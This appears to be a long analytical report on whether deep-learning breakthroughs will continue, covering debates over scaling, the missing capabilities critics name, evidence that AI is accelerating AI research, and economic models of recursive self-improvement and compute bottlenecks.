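The constant rate is the least believable assumption, because AI research has far more people and computers now than in 2012. If discoveries now come twice as fast as they did on average, the next five years are equivalent to ten years at the old rate, and the chance rises from 71 to 88 per cent. If they come half as fast, the chance falls to 48 per cent.

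### Whether scale does the work

Some researchers think the number of ideas matters less because most progress comes from growing compute. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He observes that AI researchers tend to build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first and is satisfying to them. Later, improvement levels off and the built-in knowledge hinders further progress. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which uses more compute for search and learning. He attributes this pattern to the falling price of compute. Over slightly longer than a typical research project, researchers get access to far more compute, so the methods that can use it work better.

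Chess researchers had spent years encoding human understanding of the game when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

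These are strong cases, but Sutton chose them in hindsight, and the essay leaves out methods that used a lot of compute and failed. Each winning approach also contained a discovery of its own. Convolution, for example, applies the same detector everywhere in an image. It is a human insight about pictures, and it survived because it scaled well. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Sutton himself says that AI does need fancy algorithms, as long as they scale with computation. So the bitter lesson is good advice about which discoveries will last, but it gives no reason to think that few remain.

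Dario Amodei goes further in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He stands by his "big blob of compute" hypothesis, a 2017 document in which he played down clever methods. His list of what matters includes compute, varied data, the length of training, a scalable objective and two kinds of numerical techniques that keep training stable. He thinks reinforcement learning is now repeating the history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and did much better. Reinforcement learning likewise began with maths contests and is spreading to code and many other tasks.

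Amodei's list is hard to contradict, partly because it is so broad. Predicting the next token and rewarding checked answers are both objectives that can scale, but researchers had to find them and get them to work, and no one can use the list to identify the next one. The measurements also don't settle how little cleverness matters. Ho's estimate of algorithmic progress implies that better methods supplied about 42 per cent of the growth in effective compute from 2014 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill's ninefold correction reduces that share to about 7 per cent.

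Morris credits data for the four breakthroughs he identifies, each of which let researchers learn from a new source at scale: AlexNet from ImageNet, transformers from the web, RLHF from human judgements, and reasoning models from verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that check a model's output. The methods were old. Training by cross-entropy goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the form of reinforcement learning used on language models goes back to 1992. Morris suspects that if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers would have found another way to learn from the web. He cites a team that spent about a year adjusting a different design, a state-space model, until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data.

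That team already knew what a transformer could do, so its success is weak evidence of what people would have built without one. LSTMs were the obvious substitute in 2017, and Gundlach's experiments suggest that they would have needed many times more compute to match transformers, and that the gap would have widened as models grew. The sources of data also existed before the breakthroughs, but researchers lacked a method that could make good use of them. ImageNet came out three years before AlexNet won, and compilers are older than the web. Each of Morris's events therefore needed both a source of data and a method, and calling it a data breakthrough doesn't make the next one easier to find.

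His forecast is more useful than his history because it can be tested. He expects the next big advance to come from a source of data that nobody has properly used, perhaps video or robots, rather than from better reinforcement learning or a new kind of network. Nobody can yet tell whether OpenAI's 2026 gains support or contradict this forecast without knowing what data the company trained on.

### A few deep insights or many small ones

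The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether intelligence depends on a few deep insights. Yudkowsky thought it did, and his main evidence was human evolution. A human brain is organized much like a chimpanzee's and is only three or four times as large, yet people have built cities and gone to the Moon. A modest change to an existing design apparently produced an enormous gain in ability.

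Hanson replied that most innovation in economic history comes from many small improvements. He thought a capable mind needs a large stock of knowledge more than a clever design, and he explained human success by culture, which lets people copy and build on each other's discoveries. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a database by hand since the 1980s.

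Language models support part of each view. They needed an enormous amount of knowledge, as Hanson expected, and they got it from human culture. But they learn it all from text with one general method, and the same model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. That looks more like Yudkowsky's picture than like a large collection of separate tools. Yudkowsky had little faith in neural networks in 2008, though, and didn't expect progress to depend so heavily on giant training runs.

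Hanson later used citations to measure how lumpy research is. He noted in 2018 that they are spread among papers in much the same way across academic fields, and saw no sign that AI depends on unusually big ideas. But citations are a poor measure of this, because they count how many researchers found a paper worth mentioning, not how much compute the idea saved.

Paul Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky is narrower. In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that when many people are competing to build something valuable, somebody will build a slightly worse version first. Abrupt jumps should therefore be rare, and AI should have large economic effects before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He answered the argument about chimpanzees by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could jump when selection for other things happened to produce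 it. AI companies are deliberately trying to improve useful abilities, so fewer easy gains remain.

Yudkowsky replies that some processes have thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average, and grows exponentially if each causes slightly more than one. Engineers could therefore improve a reactor steadily and still see its output change suddenly.

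A 2020 review by AI Impacts looked for large, sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, including the range of missiles, the height of buildings and the temperature at which materials superconduct. It found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate all at once, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten included nuclear weapons, the steamship Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge. The ship and the bridge both set their records mainly because someone decided to build something much bigger. AI Impacts sought out likely cases, so finding ten in 38 trends overstates how common large jumps are.

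Reasoning models were not a jump by AI Impacts' standard, which required at least ten years' worth of progress. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 was equivalent to roughly three to four years of pretraining progress. This supports Christiano's expectation of fairly smooth progress, but it doesn't show that the progress came from many small ideas, because a single discovery whose advantage grows with scale can also raise performance gradually for years. People on both sides have often treated evidence about smoothness as evidence about the number of insights, and vice versa.

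### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Even if the past contained plenty of discoveries, the next one may cost more. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. The growth rate has stayed about the same since the early 1970s, but maintaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers, so productivity per researcher must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. The study also found this pattern in other industries, products and firms. A review by Nintil mentions a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund, also from 2020, that extended the finding beyond the United States.

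Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" relies on compute getting cheaper, and a rapidly growing number of researchers made it cheaper. If that number stopped growing, compute prices would fall more slowly, and methods that depend on ever more compute would improve less over time.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. It would be odd if that took no more researchers. An earlier draft of the study put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, which is tiny by comparison.

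The objection is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it doesn't help anyone who needs the doublings to continue. Proportional gains are also the natural way to measure progress in language models, because under a scaling law, a method that halves the compute needed cuts reducible loss by the same percentage whether the training run is small or huge.

If discoveries in AI also get harder to make, their pace depends on whether total research effort grows faster than the effort each discovery takes. For example, if the effort needed for one discovery doubled every year, total research effort would also have to double every year to keep the pace steady.

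| Yearly growth in research effort | Rate of discovery after five years |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 times the present rate |
| 2 times | the present rate |
| 1.2 times | 8% of the present rate |

While investment is growing this quickly, ideas could be getting much harder to find without anyone noticing until spending slowed. Amodei gives a reason it must eventually slow. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. But a company has to order data centres a year or two in advance, and he says that if he bought enough for another tenfold rise and revenue rose only fivefold, Anthropic would go bankrupt.

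Money may not limit the best ideas, though. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Ilya Sutskever points out that AlexNet needed only two GPUs. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he guesses would be about two of today's. He complains that there are now more AI companies than ideas, because the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replies that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. Both are right about the history. A new idea can be cheap to try but expensive to test at larger scales, and a developer with fifty such ideas still has to find out which one will keep working.

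There could also be a fixed number of big discoveries, which would eventually run out. Suppose each one is equally easy to find. If only five exist and researchers found four of them in 14 years, the chance of finding the last within another five years is about 44 per cent. If fifty exist, the chance of finding at least one more in that time is about 75 per cent. Both totals are consistent with the record of four in 14 years. The gaps between Morris's discoveries were five, five and two years, which doesn't look like exhaustion, but the number of people searching rose so much over that period that discoveries could still have been running out.

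### Whether something fundamental is missing

Several leading researchers accept that discoveries will continue but think the current kind of model lacks something essential. If they are right, another ten improvements to language models would not supply what is missing.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta to build "world models" at his startup AMI and considers language models a dead end. He repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet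 nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do new tasks without training. He wants systems that learn physical rules and causes so they can predict the effects of their actions.

One of LeCun's older arguments has failed. In 2023 he warned that a model writing one token at a time would drift away from the correct answer, because each token carries some risk of an unrecoverable error. If that risk were 1 per cent, only about one answer in 23,000 would avoid such an error over 1,000 tokens. Reasoning models generate many thousands of tokens and often reach the right answer, because they can correct earlier mistakes. LeCun now concedes mathematics and programming, so his present claim is narrower and easier to defend.

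The comparison with teenagers is weaker than it sounds, because their ten hours of driving lessons build on abilities they already have. Sutskever remembers that he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, and he thinks evolution gave people a great deal of help with vision and movement. There is also some evidence that language models can be useful in physical tasks. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. With that many failures even in simulation, LeCun could easily still be right about the real world.

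François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, and he long argued that language models mostly reapply memorised patterns. Unlike most critics, he built tests that could prove him wrong. After o3's success on the first ARC test, he and his colleagues made a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025. In March 2026 they released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals players must work out by trial and error. People could solve every game, but the best models scored under 1 per cent.

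By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The perfect score came from a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. So a gap that looked fundamental in March had mostly closed within eight months and, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, without a new kind of model. The developers may have trained their models on thousands of similar games. That would be legitimate, but the scores would then be weak evidence of efficiency in Chollet's sense, since people manage the games without that practice. In 2025, Chollet had already cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from about ten years to about five, while continuing to work on an alternative that combines deep learning with a search for programs.

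Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and now another age of research "with big computers". He says that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models generalise far worse than people do. He compares a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique, and says that a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

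According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever clarified after the interview that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements without a stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore don't refute him. He can also point to a test that Epoch AI published in November 2026, in which none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task taken from its own work. But the clarification makes his claim difficult to test, because no result can count against it if scaling explains every success and the missing ingredient explains every failure. Sutskever says he has ideas about what the ingredient is but can't discuss them.

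Researchers can measure one part of his case, sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from each example. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 150 million. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, thousands of times as much, but was far worse than an educated adult at most kinds of reasoning. Konwoo Kim's team estimated that better training could reduce the data needed by a factor of five, which would close only a small part of that gap.

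Amodei agrees that this is a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. A network starts from random numbers, whereas a baby's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and learning in a lifetime. But Sutskever points out that people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. This suggests that people have a better way of learning. Even so, developers can use an inefficient method as long as they have enough data and compute. The puzzle matters most for skills with few examples to learn from.

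### Learning on the job

Sutton thinks the missing ability is continual learning. After training, a language model's parameters stay fixed however many people use it. He also doesn't think text is a good foundation. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he said that language models learn to imitate people who understand the world, and that they have no goal against which to judge whether their output is right. Patel objected that a model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of a step can be computed, while those of an action in the world have to be learned.

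Sutton argues from the bitter lesson that language models succeeded because they could use enormous amounts of compute to absorb the internet, and that they will fall behind because the internet is finite and people wrote it. By 2026 he was calling them an amazing breakthrough that covers "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he set out in July to build the rest. His company, Oak Lab, co-founded with his former student Khurram Javed, aims to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continually and runs on 20 watts, which Javed admits is impossible with today's technology.

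The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. If a model adjusts all its parameters after each new example, it damages what it learned before. Sutton proposes giving every parameter its own learning rate, so that most hardly change, and regularly adding new units with random starting values so that the network can keep learning. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch this way, and that it would perform worse than existing ones at first. He thinks large companies are too committed to their products to accept that. If he is right, heavy investment in language models could delay this discovery, even if it speeds up others.

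Amodei expects to need much less. A model can already learn from what is in its context, and he compares reading a million tokens to days or weeks of human learning. He regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. In February 2026 he saw a good chance that continual learning would be solved within one or two years, and thought that most of the economic value might arrive without it. Patel was unconvinced. He said that models do a passable job of choosing clips from his interviews, but that he can't help them improve over six months as he could with an employee. He suspects that models have done so well at programming because the codebase serves as a written memory, which most jobs don't have.

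ByteDance's EdgeBench experiments partly support each side. The agents learned on the job without changing their parameters, but they did only modestly better than repeated fresh attempts, and their runs lasted twelve hours, far less than six months.

LeCun, Chollet, Sutskever and Sutton may be describing one missing discovery or four. A system that learned as efficiently as a person might pick up physics, new games and office routines by the same means, or each could need its own solution. We also can't infer much about how long a gap will last from the fact that it exists. Critics in 2022 were right that language models were bad at multi-step reasoning, and many concluded that fixing this would require a different kind of system. Two years later, OpenAI supplied much of the missing ability by applying reinforcement learning to the kind of model the critics had faulted.

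## AI systems as a source of new deep-learning discoveries

The forecasts in the previous section assume that people will make the discoveries. If AI systems start making them, discoveries could come much faster, because the copies of a model that a company can run far outnumber the researchers it can hire.

Pachocki raised this possibility in the post where he published OpenAI's loss record. OpenAI's models began producing important new mathematics once their loss on the company's code reached about 0.76, and he thinks deep learning could be next. overfeed.news reports his forecast that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He also expects major new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would need about five months to go from 0.76 to 0.70 at the pace that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, or almost three years at the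 pace of the preceding years.

The forecast is hedged with "conceivably" and extrapolates from a single threshold in one subject. Nobody had predicted the loss at which models would become able to do mathematics, so there is little reason to trust a similar prediction for deep learning. The analogy with mathematics is easier to examine than the forecast.

### Why mathematics came first

A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, and mathematics has thousands of precisely stated open problems. A company can let a model try all of them and publish the solutions it finds, so hundreds of successes don't show that the model could solve a problem chosen in advance. Pretraining has essentially one problem, how to reach a lower loss with the same compute, and a large, well-paid workforce is already working on it.

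Training a model and measuring its loss is a clear test of a pretraining idea. But Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argues that agents find pretraining relatively hard to improve because feedback is slow and it is expensive to learn whether a change will work at scale. Agents should do better at improving prompts and the software around a model, where they can try many versions cheaply.

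Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 changes to a training method. Testing each one with 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁹ FLOP, far more than any company has. A company could instead test all of them at 10²¹ FLOP each, the best hundred at 10²³ each and the best one at 10²⁵, for a total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. However, this would probably eliminate a change that improves the scaling exponent, because its advantage in the first round might be only a few per cent. Screening at small scale works best for changes that help equally at every size, and those are rarely the most valuable ones in a large run.

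Two considerations favour Pachocki's view. First, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, so a company with well-tuned experiments can learn a lot before it pays for a large run. Second, models that are good at mathematics might improve the theory of deep learning. If someone could calculate a design's scaling exponent without training it, testing ideas would take far less compute, although nobody can yet do this for a transformer.

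### Discoveries made in public

AI systems have already improved how developers train and run models, but the published gains are small. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs, had sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent. This cut the total training time by 1 per cent. The two figures imply that the operation took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save. OpenAI later credited GPT-5.6 Sol with running the training of a small helper model that drafts tokens for a larger one, which made generating text over 15 per cent more efficient. Both gains are smaller than the Muon optimizer's 40 per cent, and the second applies to running a model rather than training it.

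For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries in three fields and checked whether the pace changed around January 2026.

They found that disclosures of software vulnerabilities have accelerated sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and AI systems demonstrably found 18 of them. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, so the new finds may include many unimportant ones.

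Mathematics had probably accelerated too, though this was harder to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers in July 2026, about twice as many as in January, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists that year. The study came out in August, before OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts and the Riemann proof, so the evidence that mathematics has accelerated is much stronger now.

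The pace of progress in algorithms showed no clear change. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, as it has since 2013. The best proven limit on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices has barely moved since 1990, and people rather than AI systems proved every improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants credited AI with five contributions, which together made up a small share of the progress. In a similar contest with an image classifier, a system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, an improvement that was not unusually large for that contest.

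METR considers several explanations for the difference. People may have spent more on AI for security, where Anthropic alone is donating up to $100 million of model use. Companies also keep their training methods secret, so discoveries about deep learning are among the least likely to appear in public records. Anthropic limits how much Claude will help outsiders train frontier models. The flat record is therefore good evidence about public contests but weak evidence about what happens inside the leading companies.

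*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes another METR experiment, which measured how much speedup agents achieved on the NanoGPT task for a given amount of spending. The agents found the first speedups cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly as spending rose. Cunningham's model predicts this pattern if agents quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle with the rest.

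### Evidence from inside the companies

In one Anthropic test, Claude has to make code that trains a small model run faster without changing the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These results are impressive, but they don't change the scaling law, because Claude only had to make the same calculation run faster, not find a better way for models to learn.

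In a more open-ended experiment, agents looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute and designing every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One would expect this transfer problem if agents are good at whatever they can test easily.

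OpenAI reported that its agents completed 23 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours without help in March 2026 and 46 per cent by October, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute spent running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures show that agents are taking over research work, but not whether they can come up with ideas worth testing.

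Google DeepMind's account of AI's role in its progress has changed. In October 2026 it reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

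The two statements may not conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need AI's help just to keep progress steady, so AI could be a major factor without speeding it up. The remark also came several weeks after the report and may refer to newer models. Google DeepMind has not published a figure for AI's contribution that would let outsiders choose between these explanations.

The strongest evidence of a speedup is METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz notes that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The company said in its stock-market filing it might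 soon meet this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this without the evidence Anthropic withheld, and METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### When improvements speed up later improvements

A one-off doubling in the pace of research would bring discoveries sooner, but the pace would then stay at the new level. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers often express this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI a company can get from a given amount of compute.

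Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and doubling efficiency doubles the research those chips can do in a month. If r is 0.5, the next doubling of efficiency takes two doublings of cumulative effort, or four times as much as before. The AI researchers work twice as fast, so that doubling takes twice as long as the last one. If r is 2, the next doubling takes only half a doubling of cumulative effort, or 1.41 times as much, so at the same doubled speed it takes 0.71 times as long.

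| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed, r = 0.5 | Months needed, r = 1 | Months needed, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3.0 |

Progress fades when r is below 1 and accelerates when it is above 1. When r is 2, the months in the column never total more than 41, however many rows we include, so the formula gives infinite efficiency after about three and a half years. Physical limits would stop the growth much earlier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out another obstacle, which is that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. If each new model takes at least three months to train and test, efficiency can't become infinite by any date, although it could still grow faster than exponentially.

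Fast progress does not prove this kind of feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that research can be fast because its baseline productivity is high, even while the effect of each improvement weakens from one model to the next. Feedback can also be strong enough to sustain acceleration before the acceleration is visible in the results. Anthropic's doubled pace is therefore compatible with an r above or below 1.

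### The compute bottleneck

The table is based on the assumption that research output grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, but research on language models also needs compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used the rest. If a company doubles its number of AI researchers without adding chips, it has less compute for each of them.

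Suppose that doubling the number of researchers without adding compute multiplies research output by only 1.26, the cube root of 2. Even if r is 2, each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.41/1.26, or about 1.12, times as long as the last, so progress slows. It would accelerate only if r were above 3. A cube root is a reasonable guess because one estimate put researchers' pay at roughly a third of the cost of developing models, and economists often use an input's share of spending to approximate how strongly output depends on it.

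Compute could be a tighter bottleneck than this. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra researchers eventually add nothing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from leading AI companies to try to measure how far researchers and compute can replace each other. In one version of their model, the two were good substitutes. In another, which accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models, adding more of one was nearly useless without more of the other. The data were not enough to show which version was right.

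Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's twofold speedup rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because extra AI labour has already made a large difference. He still thinks it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. The cube-root case is consistent with the evidence. Anthropic's researchers estimated in March 2026 that Claude let them produce about four times as much, and the cube root of 4 is about 1.6, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic thinks the fourfold estimate was somewhat too high and its compute was also growing.

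### Estimates of the feedback

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR announced in July 2026, tries to quantify the whole loop. It estimates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. It takes both rates to be threefold a year, which gives an r of 1. It also estimates that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or increase it by about 15 per cent per point.

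The observed figure was about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over that interval the reported benefit to Anthropic's researchers rose from roughly nothing to fourfold, which is about what sixteen successive increases of 9 per cent produce. The benefit would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold. By this calculation the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration. But the 9 per cent is an average over the whole interval, so it would not show a recent increase, and newer models have probably helped more per point than older ones did.

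The result also depends heavily on the assumed value of r. The paper cites several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each implies a different threshold if research inputs keep tripling.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, small runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
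| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times (Anson Ho's later guess, including post-training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's later guess, the observed 9 per cent would be above the threshold. If the true benefit to researchers were twofold instead of fourfold, the figure would be only 4 per cent per point, which is below the threshold again. We therefore can't tell from existing data whether the feedback is strong enough. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) says that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming and that an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible.

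The paper also describes ways an acceleration could start and then fade. AI may improve only some parts of the training process. If two parts each use half the compute and AI reduces one part's use to zero, the total halves and that part can yield no further savings. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent is a small example. Agents may also get much better at optimising whatever a benchmark measures without finding a way for models to learn efficiently in new situations, an ability that Sutskever and Sutton consider missing. The paper adds that a system built for narrow optimisation might still find such a method by chance.

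Anthropic responds that large ideas matter less than people assume. It says that discoveries like the transformer arrive years apart, that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude now does this well. This is plausible for everyday progress. But Gundlach's results suggest that the transformer alone contributed more than all the small improvements to models and training from 2012 to 2023, so automating only small improvements would miss much of what produced the long-run gain.

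### Improvements that depend on scale

A high estimate of r may also be misleading if past improvements got much of their value from growing training runs, because new methods would not get that extra benefit with a fixed number of chips. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, progress would stop at the limit until the company bought more chips, however good AI became at research.

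Davidson accepts the objection but thinks it weakens the case for acceleration only slightly. He guesses that companies measure efficiency gains from one year's model to the next, when compute has grown perhaps threefold, rather than over a decade, when it has grown a millionfold. If so, the estimate would leave out most of the extra benefit from scale.

In his invented example, the apparent gain over a year is 3.3 times, but it falls to 2.5 times when compute is held constant. If research inputs tripled over that year, r would fall from 1.1 to 0.8, which changes the prediction from acceleration to slowdown. Davidson may be right that scale-dependence has a small effect on r, but a small effect is enough to change the prediction if r is close to 1.

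Researchers might also respond to a shortage of compute by looking for different ideas. Companies have concentrated on methods that work in larger and larger runs because they kept buying chips. If they could not buy more, they would have reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, as university researchers and contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun do now. The speedrun shows that gains at a fixed size are possible, though most came from ideas that others had already published.

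### Measurements that would decide

The most useful figure would be the yearly efficiency gain at constant compute, measured with the extra training run that Davidson proposes. Outsiders would also need to know how much the company spent on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. Together, these figures would give a much better estimate of r than the current one, which uses an efficiency gain from a 2024 study and no data on how companies divide their research spending.

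A company could test whether compute is a bottleneck by randomly giving some teams more AI labour, some more compute and some both, then comparing the improvements they find. If teams with extra AI labour alone did almost as well as those with both, compute would not yet be a serious limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but better informed than those of outsiders.

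Testing Pachocki's forecast requires a record of the discoveries. For each change adopted in pretraining, OpenAI could log who or what proposed it, how many alternatives were tested, and how much compute the change saved at two or more model sizes. Public claims rarely include savings at more than one size. A hundred AI-proposed changes that each saved 1 per cent of compute would together cut it by a factor of 2.7 if their effects fully compounded. A single AI-proposed change that cut compute by a factor of 1.2 in a small run and 10 in a large one would be more valuable, and would be the first known case of an AI system discovering something comparable to the transformer.
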